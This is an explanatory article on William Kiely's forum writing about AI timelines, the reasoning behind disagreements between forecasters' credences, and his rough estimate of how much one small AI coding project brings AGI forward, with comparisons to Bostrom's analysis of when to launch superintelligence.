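# William Kiely on AI timelines: his forecasts and analysis

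## Who William Kiely is and what he has written about AI timelines

William Kiely is a forecaster who has long commented on the Effective Altruism Forum (EA Forum) and LessWrong as WilliamKiely. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money or time. LessWrong is a related community interested in reasoning under uncertainty and the risks of advanced AI. Kiely has mostly written comments; one copy of his EA Forum profile lists 413, and he has added at least thirty since. Many are about donation matching, factory farming or elections, and those about AI are usually a few paragraphs in reply to someone else's post. His longest piece on AI timing is a post that roughly calculates how much sooner advanced AI will arrive because of one small project. He has also recommended an old forum post that answers the usual case for faster progress, noting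 that important people in AI still make that case.

An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will pass some milestone. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, the milestone is the point at which AI has "truly transformative effects on the world". More often it is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work people can do. Definitions of AGI also vary, so two people can forecast different years for it just because they define it differently. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines it as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", as quoted in Obsolete's *End of an Era*.

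Since nobody knows the date, an AI timeline is most useful as a probability for each year, and a single year is shorthand for those probabilities. Single-year estimates can change quickly, as they did on Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts on questions with written resolution rules. According to If Anyone Builds It's *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, the Metaculus community expected the first "truly general AI" in 2049 when forecasting in 2021, in 2037 when forecasting in 2022, and in 2033 when forecasting in 2023.

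In a discussion of polls that ask forum readers how far they agree with a statement, Kiely liked the idea of treating the scale as a credence, the probability a person assigns to a claim. Agreement would be 100%, neutrality 50%, and disagreement 0%, so the gap between 20% and 40% would have a concrete meaning. Ben Millwood, another commenter, wondered whether a poll should capture how strongly a thing is true as well as how sure people are of it, and Kiely replied that each question could specify its own scale. During the pandemic, Kiely also made a version of the party game Wits & Wagers, scored by spreadsheet, in which players give a probability to every range of answers instead of betting on one.

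Much of Kiely's writing on AI consists of BOTECs (back-of-the-envelope calculations), which multiply a few rough estimates to find the size of an effect. One example is about *Writing Doom*, a 2024 short film about superintelligence. Marcus Abramovitch was comparing AI safety videos by viewing minutes per dollar, and Kiely asked how the film would do. He multiplied its 507,000 views by its 27 minutes, guessed that the average viewer watched a third, and got 4,563,000 minutes. He then divided by the film's $20,000 prize, as a stand-in for its production cost, to get 228 minutes per dollar. Both the one-third share and the $20,000 cost are uncertain, and halving the first or doubling the second would halve the result. Kiely did not know how to adjust for quality. He suspected that a minute of such a film changes more minds than a minute of the average safety video, though he did not expect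 the film to produce any researchers.

He checks other people's figures in the same way. AI Safety Camp, which trains people entering the field, reported spending $12,000 to $30,000 for each new researcher it produced. A commenter had called the Camp about fifty times cheaper than MATS, another training programme. That would put MATS at $600,000 to $1.5 million per researcher, and Kiely asked whether the ratio still looked right. The discussion turned to cost per participant, a more plausible reading of the comparison. The Camp's $600 to $3,000 per participant would imply $30,000 to $150,000 at MATS, and the guess in the thread for MATS was about $50,000.

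### How he came to the subject

Kiely counts *Superintelligence*, which he read in 2015, as his first real exposure to the argument that AI could be dangerous. In the book, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that a machine far more capable than people could escape their control. In March of that year, Kiely also finished *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a work of fan fiction by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk.

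Kiely told this story in reply to *Predictable updating about AI risk*, a 2023 essay by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. Carlsmith admitted that for years he had understood the arguments about AI risk without feeling their force. The newest language models then alarmed him, even though they did roughly what he had expected, and he considered this a mistake. Someone who expects to be more worried once advanced AI arrives, and who trusts that later judgement, should be more worried now, because a credence should equal the average of the credences one expects to hold later. It follows that no one should expect a credence to have more than a 50% chance of doubling, or more than a 10% chance of growing tenfold. Carlsmith's own estimates had failed a related check. He had given a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 and a 65% chance that the relevant kind of AI would exist by then. These estimates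 imply only about an 8% chance of catastrophe if such systems do exist, and he expected to be much more worried than that when faced with one.

Kiely reported no such gap between what he believed and what he felt. He wrote that he had never needed to picture how AI might kill everyone, because since childhood he had expected humanity to die out somehow before it settled other stars. If people go on to build civilisations around hundreds of billions of stars, everyone alive today is in a tiny first fraction of all the humans who will ever live, which he called "an extraordinary thing to just assume". So he already expected extinction when he read about AI, and he found a possible cause in the book.

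This is an informal version of the doomsday argument, which the physicist Brandon Carter and the philosopher John Leslie developed in the 1980s. The formal version starts from two hypotheses about how many humans will ever live, say 200 billion or 200 trillion. Roughly 100 billion have been born so far. The argument then asks each person to reason as though they were a random draw from all humans, past and future. Under that assumption the chance of having any particular place in the birth order is 1/N, where N is the total. A place near number 100 billion is therefore a thousand times more likely if the total is 200 billion than if it is 200 trillion, and Bayes' rule multiplies the odds accordingly:

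odds of the small total, after = odds of the small total, before × (200 trillion ÷ 200 billion)

Someone who began with only a 1% credence in the small total ends with about 91%.

The effect is much larger on the scale Kiely had in mind. A hundred billion star systems with ten billion people each, counted for only one generation, make 10^21 people. The multiplier is five billion when compared with a total of 200 billion. If fully accepted, the argument would leave the galactic future with almost no probability, whatever a person thought beforehand. Kiely does not go that far. He says he never assumed such a future was extremely unlikely, only that extinction comes first in the median scenario. Someone who gave the doomsday argument only a fair chance of being sound would reach about the same view.

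The standard reply is that the argument leaves out a piece of evidence, the fact that the person reasoning exists at all. If a larger total population offers more chances to exist, then existing is evidence for the larger total, in proportion to its size. Bostrom named this the self-indication assumption. In the example, it multiplies the odds of the large total by a thousand and the birth-order step divides them by a thousand, so a person who began at 1% stays at 1%. Bostrom also pointed out that, under this assumption, a philosopher comparing two theories of the universe should be nearly certain of the one with a trillion times as many observers before anybody runs an experiment. Philosophers still disagree about whether this result or the doomsday argument's conclusion is harder to accept, so the argument is neither established nor refuted and is weak support for a forecast.

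If an AI killed everyone and then filled the galaxy, the explanation would work only if the AI's minds did not count as observers. If they did, people today would still be improbably early. A related question came up in a forum poll on extinction. Kiely read a footnote in the poll as implying that a world in which AI had wiped out humanity would not count as extinct as long as the AI survived. He objected that this changed the ordinary meaning of the poll's statement, and he answered as though the footnote were absent. Toby Tremlett, replying for the poll, said he might reword the footnote so that surviving AI would count as intelligent life only if it was conscious or had moral value.

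The argument also gives no date. If the total is 200 billion and births continue at around 130 million a year, the second 100 billion births would take nearly eight centuries. Any reason to expect AGI in a particular decade has to come from the technology.

In a discussion of how spending on animal welfare or global health affects the far future, Kiely guessed that most of the expected impact lies in what he calls "big futures", where intelligent life from Earth avoids catastrophe and settles other galaxies. This is consistent with expecting extinction in the median case, because an outcome with less than even odds can still account for most of the expected impact.

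### What forecasts are for

Kiely takes extinction as the median case, but he thinks people should argue for neither pessimism nor optimism. He was responding to a video about humanity's future by melodysheep, the film-maker John Boswell, subtitled "A case for optimism". Kiely wrote that setting out to argue for optimism is a little like choosing the conclusion before doing the reasoning. He thinks people should estimate how likely different futures are and what would make each more or less likely, and that whether anyone is an optimist is then a question of words. He also worried that people who call themselves optimists will find it hard to change their minds when the evidence changes. He complained that the video gave no argument for its claim that a self-sustaining settlement on another planet would make the chance of extinction "plummet".

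A commenter named Jelle replied with Boswell's own account. Boswell had set out to make a "final warning" but changed his mind over two years of research. He came to think that only a truly apocalyptic event could stop humanity, and that optimism puts people on the right footing for the centuries ahead. Kiely would want to see the estimate behind the first claim. The second is about motivation, so it could hold even for someone who thought the odds were grim.

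Kiely also relayed Miles Brundage's doubts that better AI forecasts would change what people do. On 3 July 2022 Brundage, who then worked on policy at OpenAI, published *Why AGI timeline research/discourse might be overrated* on the EA Forum, questioning the effort that effective altruists put into timelines. Brundage (2022) argued that surveys and expert statements had already shown AGI this century to be a serious possibility, and that more evidence of the same kind would not move the people who still doubted it. He thought most of the useful actions, such as better risk assessment and a start on serious regulation, were the same across any reasonable range of dates. He added that in about a decade of policy work he had seen few cases where a firmer timeline would have helped much.

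One reader pointed out to Brundage that doubling the probability of AGI within ten years can justify doubling the budget of a very expensive project, such as funding a preferred AI lab. A related objection was that a technology that takes thirty years to produce benefits loses more than half its importance if the median date for AGI is twenty years away. Brundage agreed that funding a lab could be more sensitive to timelines than the policies he had in mind, though less so than it first appeared, and said he would probably mention it as a prominent counterexample in a rewrite.

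Two years later Brundage changed his mind on part of this. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, he wrote that he now thought most policymakers would not act unless they saw the situation as urgent, and that where it is urgent, somebody has to explain credibly why. His example was COVID, which arrived after many warnings about pandemic preparedness. Kiely quoted the passage in a comment under the 2022 post, introducing it with the word "Today". Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, reports that Brundage announced his departure on the Wednesday of that week, which dates the comment to 23 October 2024.

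Brundage reversed only part of his view. In 2024 he repeated that many of the right policies hardly depend on the exact date. But he no longer believed that the work of persuasion was mostly finished, so forecasts now mattered to him mainly as a way of getting others to act. He had doubts about that too, and acknowledged in the same essay that forecasting might become very rigorous while policy stayed slow. He also called AGI "an overloaded phrase" there, one that suggests a yes-or-no event where he saw degrees.

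Kiely shared the passage without saying whether he agreed with it. Brundage asked for measurements of AI capabilities, and extrapolations from them, that would show the urgency "truthfully and persuasively". That fits awkwardly with Kiely's complaint about the video, because a forecaster who wants an audience to feel urgency has a conclusion in mind before making an estimate. If the forecast showed long timelines, reporting it truthfully would make the case for urgency less persuasive.

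## His forecasts and his account of disagreement between forecasters

Kiely has no confirmed public forecast of when AGI will arrive, and no confirmed comments on Metaculus's AGI questions or on other people's timeline models. But he has written about what it means for two forecasters to disagree, and his account applies to AGI dates as much as to any other probabilistic forecast.

### Unequal credences

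In *Thinking out loud about credences and PDFs for credences*, a comment on the EA Forum, Kiely imagines two people, one who gives a claim a 0.3% chance of being true and one who gives it 30%. The person at 0.3% has to be at least 99% confident that 30% is too high. The person at 30% can consistently think there is a 50% chance that 0.3% is the best credence anyone could have on the available information. So only the person at 0.3% needs an explanation of why the other is wrong. Kiely considers saying that highly confident people bear the burden of proof, but decides that this is not quite his point. He thinks he might just be saying that high confidence requires strong evidence, but suspects he is saying more.

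Kiely treats a credence as an average of possible estimates. He suggests that anyone with a single number can restate it as a probability density function (PDF), a curve that gives a weight to every possible estimate from 0 to 100%. Very different curves can have the same average. A poker player who puts a hand at about 50% might think the true odds are a few points away from that, and be quite confident that they are between 30% and 70%. In Kiely's other example, someone gives a claim about 15% on first impression. An hour of research would probably show the claim to be very likely false but might show it to be probably true, so this person is more than 80% confident of finishing the hour either below 3% or above 50%. This is consistent with a credence of 15% now. For instance, a 61% chance of ending at 1%, a 19% chance of ending at 60% and a 20% chance of staying at 15% average out to 15%.

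Kiely asked whether this uncertainty about one's own credence has a name. Philosophers usually call it second-order probability, and they call a credence resilient if new evidence would barely move it. A related idea is the imprecise credence, which is an interval instead of a single number. The EA Forum's *Credence* entry gives the example of a person whose credence that a candidate will win an election is the whole interval from 0.6 to 0.65. But Kiely's argument relies on an average, which an interval doesn't have because the numbers inside it carry no weights.

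His 99% figure follows from the averaging rule in Carlsmith's essay. Call the better-informed credence C. For the person at 0.3%, C has to average 0.003, and it cannot be negative. Suppose this person allowed a 2% chance that C would be 30% or more. That alone would add at least 0.02 × 0.3 = 0.006 to the average, which is already twice what it should be, and nothing could bring it down again. The largest chance that fits is:

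0.003 ÷ 0.3 = 0.01

That is 1%, which leaves at least 99% for everything below 30%. The general rule, Markov's inequality, is that a quantity that is never negative has at most a 1 in k chance of reaching k times its average.

The person at 30% has much more freedom. Equal chances that better information would lead to 0.3% and to 59.7% give the right average:

0.5 × 0.003 + 0.5 × 0.597 = 0.3

The person at 30% can put the chance of ending at 0.3% higher than Kiely's 50%. It can be as high as 70% if the only alternative is ending certain that the claim is true.

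The same calculation works for any two credences, a and b, where a is the lower. The lower forecaster can assign at most an a ÷ b chance that better information would lead to a credence of b or above. The higher forecaster can assign at most a (1 − b) ÷ (1 − a) chance that it would lead to a credence of a or below.

| Lower credence | Higher credence | Most the lower forecaster can allow for the higher figure | Most the higher forecaster can allow for the lower figure |
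| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3% | 30% | 1% | 70% |
| 30% | 70% | 43% | 43% |
| 70% | 99.7% | 70% | 1% |

If one forecaster says 30% and another says 70%, neither has to be more confident than the other that the other is wrong. If they say 70% and 99.7%, the gap is smaller, but the one at 99.7% has to explain the disagreement. The asymmetry therefore comes from how close a credence is to 0 or 1, and it applies equally to sceptics and believers.

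### When a low credence is reasonable

The person at 0.3% may still be right. If a raffle has 1,000 tickets and three prizes, someone who gives a particular ticket a 0.3% chance of winning already has the account Kiely asks for, because anyone can count the tickets. Many specific claims also deserve a low credence by default. At most three of ten mutually exclusive outcomes can each have a probability of 30%, so giving 30% to each of ten possible years for the arrival of AGI would be a mistake whatever the evidence about AI.

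In Kiely's proof, whether a credence is "wrong" depends on where it would end up with better information. Someone at 0.3% who has seen evidence the other person hasn't can therefore still think 30% was perfectly reasonable given what the other person knew.

The argument is probably most useful as a check on one's own low numbers. If the person at 0.3% grants a 5% chance that better information would support 30%, because the other forecaster is competent, then their credence has to be at least 0.05 × 0.3 = 1.5%, five times the original 0.3%. To be consistent, they have to either raise their forecast or lower the 5%.

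Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) made a real forecast of about this size in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*. The contest they were entering defined the milestone as something like AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. They pointed out that this is a much higher bar than expensive superhuman AI, or cheap AI that is good at some things and bad at others. They multiplied the probabilities of the steps they thought necessary. In a forum discussion, one of them gave the product as 0.4%, with individual steps between 16% and 95%, and said that the low total came precisely from their uncertainty about the future. The 2043 deadline is still about sixteen years away.

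Kiely's argument applies here too, though the comparison is not his. A forecaster who gives 0.4% has to be nearly 99% sure that 30% is too high, however uncertain each step looks on its own. Multiplying the steps' probabilities can produce this confidence by accident when the same mistake would affect every step. Suppose a forecast has ten steps, and the forecaster thinks the whole problem is equally likely to be easy, so that each step has a 90% chance, or hard, so that each has a 10% chance. Each step then looks like 50%, and multiplying ten of those gives about 0.1%. But there is a 50% chance that the problem is easy, in which case all ten steps succeed about 35% of the time, so the right answer is about 17%.

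A forecaster can avoid this mistake by estimating each step on the assumption that the earlier ones have succeeded. In the example, success at the first step makes it likelier that the problem is easy, which should raise the estimate for the second step from 50% to 82%, and the estimates for later steps further still. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders structured their estimate this way, but a critic in the forum discussion still thought it required too many separate things to go right. The disagreement is about whether their later estimates rise enough, which a reader can judge only by going through the steps one by one.

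### Uncertainty that information can remove

Someone who gives a 30% probability can think that a forecast of 0.3% is quite possibly right only if better information could change their own estimate. Suppose everyone knows that 30 of the 100 balls in an urn are red, and the question is whether a ball drawn from it will be red. No research before the draw would improve the 30% estimate, so the person who gives it can be certain that 0.3% is wrong. This uncertainty is aleatoric, meaning that it is due to chance. If nobody has counted the balls, there is also epistemic uncertainty, which more knowledge would remove.

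Kiely used this distinction in comments on the 2024 US presidential election. He thinks elections usually have little aleatoric uncertainty, so Donald Trump was already very likely to win a few days beforehand and "we just didn't know that". He first gave Trump a 65% chance, then moved to about 50% because he knew less than the people behind the election models and betting markets. A week before the vote, he estimated that one more vote for Kamala Harris in Pennsylvania had a 1 in 874,000 chance of changing who became president. He got this by multiplying a 1 in 306,000 chance of a tie in the state by a 35% chance that the state would be decisive. Eric Neyman, who had written a forum post on the value of a vote, had earlier estimated 1 in 3.4 million. He replied that he too had reached about 1 in a million by the final week, and that his earlier figure was about right at the time because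 it was not yet clear that the race would stay close. Most of the gap between their estimates therefore came from new information. Another commenter, David T, agreed that chance played a fairly small part in the election but doubted that anyone could have removed the rest of the uncertainty. Polls go wrong because some people refuse to answer and others decide late, the error differs each time, and spending more money does not obviously fix it. Kiely maintained that a well-informed forecaster could have justified more than 65%, though he could not name the information that would have been enough. Trump's win is weak evidence for Kiely's view, since it was less than twice as likely on a 90% forecast as on a 50% one.

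### A dispute about 2027

The date of AGI is uncertain in both ways, and forecasters now disagree about it by large factors. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group that wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, published *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, which gives a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. An example that is not Kiely's shows what disagreeing with this forecast can involve. A forecaster who gives the same milestone a 1% chance can allow at most a 2.9% chance that better information would support 35% or more, and at most a 1.5% chance that it would support 65% or more.

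A forecaster who gives 35% could think it as likely as not that 1% is right, because equal chances of ending up at 1% and at 69% average out to 35%. A forecaster who gives 65% could think there is at most a 35% chance that 1% or less is right, even if the only alternative were certainty that AI will get there in time. The top of the range therefore needs more explanation than the bottom, though still much less than the 1% forecast does.

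The project's main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one lab. The forecaster at 1% could dispute that estimate, or accept it and argue that thirteen months is too short for faster research to produce AI that beats top experts at virtually everything. The second argument initially looks stronger because it requires no inside knowledge of the lab, but it has to be strong enough to justify 97% confidence. The fact that people have often predicted AGI too early would not be enough, because the project's members have not been saying "next year" all along. Before this update, even the member with the shortest timelines gave only even odds that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would arrive before 2029. Such a large change in one update also gives the project reason to expect its forecasts to change again, in either direction.

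The deadline is close enough for the disagreement to be tested soon, but one result would be much stronger evidence than the other. If AI reaches the milestone in time, that will favour the 35% forecast over the 1% forecast by 35 to 1. If 2027 passes without it, that will favour the 1% forecast by only about 1.5 to 1, since a forecaster at 35% also thought AI would probably miss the deadline. That would be weak evidence that the forecaster at 1% had the better judgement.

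Other forecasts give much later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from June 2026, reports a median of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with an unusually good record on earlier questions. The institute polled them in April and May about a different milestone, AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, and asked them to assume it arrives this century. This milestone is easier in that it excludes physical work and doesn't require beating top experts, but "every" occupation is stricter than "virtually all" tasks. A median is also only the date by which a forecaster thinks the chance reaches 50%. Two people with a median of 2050 might put the chance of arrival before 2028 at 5% and 0.1%, and by Kiely's argument the one who said 0.1% would have far more to explain.

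## How much one small AI project hastens AGI, and whether that does harm

Kiely wrote *A BOTEC Estimating the Effects of an AI Capabilities Project* in response to a thread about an engineer who was building a tool to automate some coding as a side project. The engineer knew about the risks of advanced AI but doubted that such a small project affected them much. Two other people in the thread had argued that such work brings AGI closer and makes a bad outcome more likely. Kiely took both claims as given and tried to estimate the size of the effect.

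He did not send the result to the engineer. He wrote that it would be inappropriate to answer a polite reply with a long analysis of how many more people would die. After a commenter mistook the post for such an answer, he changed the heading "My response" to one about small machine-learning projects in general.

Kiely assumed that hastening AGI is dangerous and estimated how much harm the project does if that is true. His calculation is therefore not evidence for the assumption.

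### Seventeen years of life

Kiely stipulated that the project takes 0.2 FTE-years. An FTE-year is one person working full time for a year, about 2,000 hours, so the project takes 400 hours. He found that it would shorten the lives of existing people by around 17 years in total, or about 370 hours for every hour worked. The division is right:

17 × 8,760 hours ÷ 400 hours ≈ 372

Seventeen years spread over 8 billion people is about 0.07 seconds each. The total is an expected value, an average over everything that might happen, so the project may still be very unlikely to make a detectable difference. His estimate for a vote in Pennsylvania was also an expected value, based on a tiny chance of affecting a very large number of people.

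The total is the product of three factors: the number of people, the acceleration (how much earlier AGI arrives because of the project), and the life each person loses per year of acceleration. If, for illustration, each person loses one year of life per year of acceleration, a total of 17 years means that the project brings AGI forward by 0.07 seconds. If each person loses ten years per year of acceleration, the same total means 0.007 seconds.

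Those are very small accelerations. If 100,000 people worked full time on making AI more capable, and each contributed equally to a year's progress, 0.2 FTE-years would bring AGI forward by about 63 seconds, some 900 times as much as 0.07 seconds. An extra worker probably adds less than the average one, since people duplicate each other's work, but even one who added a nine-hundredth as much would hasten AGI by about 0.07 seconds. Anyone who accepts Kiely's premises and finds 17 years absurdly high would have to think that the side project does less than a thousandth as much as average work in the field, or that hastening AGI by a year takes much less than a year of life from each person.

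### What his readers objected to

One commenter saw the tool as part of a long history of using computers to design better computers, going back to Carver Mead, a chip design pioneer who realised that people did not have to cut the masking film for each transistor by hand. The commenter thought Kiely's reasoning could be used to condemn every improvement in computing, and that this might be why the engineer was brushing people off. Kiely replied that persuading the engineer would indeed take an explanation of why this project hastens AI, but that his post was not meant to do that.

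His reply is fair, but it doesn't answer the objection. A better answer is that the harm depends on how much an hour of work hastens AGI. If an hour spent on payroll software hastens it a thousandth as much as an hour spent on the engineer's tool, other people lose about 22 minutes of life, and useful payroll software could easily be worth that. So on Kiely's premises nearly all work on computing does some harm, but it is harmful overall only where that harm exceeds the benefit.

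A second commenter thought the main risk comes from work that advances the frontier of research, most of which happens at the big labs. The average project might slow progress toward AGI by distracting people from that work, though it might also draw more people into the field. On this view, the risk from the engineer's tool depends mainly on whether researchers at the big labs would use it or something it inspired.

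Kiely called this a great point. He still leaned towards thinking that any capabilities work hastens AGI, but he found it plausible that frontier work hastens it so much more that his estimate for an average project would be a poor guide to this one. He also saw that an engineer who tinkers at home instead of joining a major lab might then be doing good. That depends on whether the engineer would otherwise have taken the lab job, since a side project still adds some capabilities work if the alternative was no AI work.

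Such tools probably vary widely in their effects. Most will never have a user at a major lab, and a few will have thousands. The average effect can therefore be a sensible estimate for someone who knows nothing about a project, even if it is far too high for almost every project. An engineer who knows that nobody at a lab will use the tool can reasonably assume a much lower figure than Kiely's.

Another reader complained that Kiely had counted only the harms, which would make anything look bad. Kiely answered that the engineer had doubted the harm and presumably already knew the benefits. He thought the harm probably outweighed the benefits, because the project had no safety angle, and he invited anyone who disagreed to estimate the benefits. The reader repeated the complaint without offering an estimate.

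To offset the loss of seventeen years of life, or about 149,000 hours, the tool would have to save, for example, 10,000 programmers about 15 hours each, if an hour of saved work is worth as much as an hour of life. Few side projects save that much time, and one that did would probably have AI researchers among its users and so hasten AGI by more. Kiely's answer therefore seems right about ordinary benefits such as saved time. But AGI itself might be a benefit, and hastening it would bring that benefit sooner too.

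### The flaw he found himself

Kiely noticed this in a later comment. If nobody can change how likely AI is to go well, hastening AGI only makes the outcome come sooner. Everyone dies earlier if AI goes badly, and people get what he called "utopian civilization for longer" if it goes well. He thought the second effect seemed larger, which would make acceleration good, and said he would think about it more.

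A simple formula shows when he is right. The formula and the numbers in this example are illustrative and are not his. For each year of acceleration, the average person's net loss in years of life is:

net loss = p + rL − (1 − p)b

Here p is the chance that AI causes a catastrophe that kills everyone. If that happens, a year of acceleration makes it happen a year sooner, so each person loses one year. The added risk from each year of acceleration is r, and L is the number of years a person loses if AI goes badly instead of well. The number of years a person gains from each year of acceleration if AI goes well is b.

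With p = 0.3, b = 0.75 and L = 140, the net loss when r is zero is 0.3 − 0.7 × 0.75 = −0.225 years, a gain of about 82 days per person. Acceleration does net harm once rL exceeds 0.225, or r exceeds about 0.16 percentage points. If one more year of preparation would cut the risk from 30% to 29.8%, losing that year does more harm than good. At r = 1 percentage point, each person loses almost 1.2 years per year of acceleration.

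The project's size multiplies the formula's result, so it cannot turn a loss into a gain. The frontier objection could shrink Kiely's 17 years to almost nothing, but whether those years are lost or gained depends on p, r, L and b.

The value of r is the hardest of these to estimate, because it depends on what people would have done with the lost year. In the old forum post that Kiely recommends, the author argues that general progress brings new problems forward at almost the same rate as the ability to cope with them, so the long-run outcome depends on which kinds of progress go faster. A tool that sped up safety research as much as everything else would leave r near zero. But a coding tool does little for the people who write laws or negotiate treaties, and not all safety research is programming. Some added risk therefore seems likely, and in the example even a very small increase is enough.

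### Whether delay helps people now alive

Bostrom, whose book first persuaded Kiely that AI could be dangerous, has since analyzed the same problem in detail. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026), he counts only the interests of people who already exist, as Kiely does in his 17-year figure. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease because, he argues, everyone now alive will die without it.

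In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. If superintelligence goes well, everyone then has the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. Launching immediately beats never launching if (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, where x is the chance that everyone dies, so it is better for any x below about 97%. If success added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33%.

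Bostrom then lets the risk fall over time as safety research advances. The tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* include Kiely's case, in which waiting does not reduce the risk. In that case, launching immediately is best even at a 95% risk of catastrophe, though never at 99%. If safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, the best delay is about eight months at an initial risk of 20% and more than nine years at 50%. If it removes 90% a year, the best delay at 50% is only 1.7 years.

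The formula for net loss is the slope of Bostrom's equation at the moment of launch, so we can use his numbers in it. He sets L at 1,400 years. He assumes people have 40 years left on average and gives each person a 1 in 40 chance of dying each year, so avoiding that risk for a year is worth 1,400 ÷ 40 = 35 years. Subtracting the year that survivors would have lived while waiting gives b = 34. If p is still 30%, acceleration does harm only when r exceeds 1.7 percentage points, about ten times the limit in the first example.

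But a 1 in 40 chance of death would mean 200 million deaths a year. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or 0.78% of the population. His model spreads deaths evenly over time, while most people now alive will die decades from now. If AGI is only a few years away, it is better to use the actual death rate, which implies far fewer deaths from a short delay.

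| Assumptions, with p = 30% | Deaths per year before AGI | L (years) | b (years) | Added risk at which acceleration starts to do harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First example | 1.25% | 140 | 0.75 | 0.16 percentage points |
| Bostrom's model | 2.5% | 1,400 | 34 | 1.7 percentage points |
| Actual death rate, 1,400-year lives | 0.78% | 1,400 | 9.9 | 0.47 percentage points |
| Actual death rate, 140-year lives | 0.78% | 140 | 0.09 | Harmful even with no added risk |

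The last row is a problem for Kiely's objection. With a 30% risk and the actual death rate, acceleration helps existing people only if they can expect more than about 184 years of life after a good outcome, even when r is zero. If each of those years is twice as good as a year now, about 92 are enough. Kiely's argument therefore depends on people having very long or very good lives after a good outcome. He may well accept this, since his word "utopian" suggests that he had such lives in mind.

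How fast safety research reduces the risk matters just as much. If it removes 10% of a 30% risk each year, losing a year adds about 3 percentage points to the risk, and acceleration does harm in every row. If it removes only 1%, losing a year adds about 0.3 points, and acceleration helps in the second and third rows but does harm in the other two.

An average over everyone alive also hides a conflict between young and old, which Bostrom discusses. A healthy 20-year-old already has the death rate that his model gives everyone after AGI, so b is zero for that person and acceleration can only do harm. An 80-year-old with a 5% chance of dying in the next year has a b of 69. With p at 30% and r at 1 percentage point, the 20-year-old loses about 14 expected years for each year of acceleration, while the 80-year-old gains about 34.

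Most of these gains are centuries away, so they shrink quickly if people care less about the distant future. With a discount rate of 3% a year, the highest risk worth accepting to launch now rather than never falls from 97% to about 44%.

Bostrom's advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He expects safety research to go fastest just after AGI becomes possible, when researchers have the system itself to study, so he would hurry to that point and then pause briefly before full deployment. This gives the engineer some support, because the tool would hasten only the first stage, where losing a year reduces safety less. But much of the reason for hurrying disappears if nobody pauses, and the engineer can't control whether anyone does. Bostrom notes that the leading developer is only a few months ahead, which leaves little time for a pause unless its competitors agree to one.

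In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom, a mathematical statistician who counts Bostrom among the main influences on his thinking about AI, objects to the paper's whole approach and finds it reckless. He thinks people care about more than their own years of life, and few would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. He wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds superintelligence, and complains that Bostrom does not mention consent. It is reasonable to demand this of whoever decides to launch, but the demand is harder to apply to a side project that takes 0.07 seconds from each person, since people impose larger risks on strangers every time they drive.

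Haggstrom also complains that Bostrom leaves out future generations. Bostrom acknowledges this and says a full judgement would have to include them. Including them changes the result enormously. If civilisation would otherwise last a million years, starting its good period a year earlier adds about a millionth to it, so an added extinction risk of one in a million is enough to cancel the gain. If most of the expected impact lies in Kiely's "big futures", the flaw he found matters only if r is almost exactly zero.

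### When AI does part of the research

The engineer wanted to automate some coding, and AI can now do much of it. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes AI completing very large software tasks when the results are easy to check. AI does better when it can improve many small pieces step by step than when the software depends on clever ideas or a careful overall design. In a separate piece about a prediction by the AI company Anthropic, Redwood Research expected that by early 2027 AI might roughly double the speed of research engineering at the leading companies.

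This makes the second commenter's question easier to answer in general. Labs use coding tools, so automating code can hasten AGI. Those tools also make a side project less important, because a lab that wants a small tool can have an AI write one. If the engineer's project gives a lab a tool one day sooner than the lab would have had its own, the project should be credited with that day, not with everything the tool does afterwards.

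Faster coding speeds up research by a smaller factor. Most of the AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* said that the time experiments take to run would be the main limit on faster progress. If coding takes a third of the time needed for a result and experiments take the rest, doubling the speed of coding makes research only 1.2 times as fast, and even instant coding makes it only 1.5 times as fast. AI could still help more by choosing better experiments or making them cheaper to run.

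METR (2025), an organisation that measures AI capabilities, asked forecasters about a larger speed-up. It asked how likely it was that effective compute would grow by at least as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from the start of 2018, which would be a threefold acceleration. Effective compute counts better algorithms as extra computing power.

At that pace, a tool that would once have saved the field an hour saves only 20 minutes, so the same 400 hours of work would bring AGI forward by a third as much. Work done before the speed-up keeps its full effect if it makes the speed-up start an hour sooner, because everything afterwards then happens an hour sooner too.
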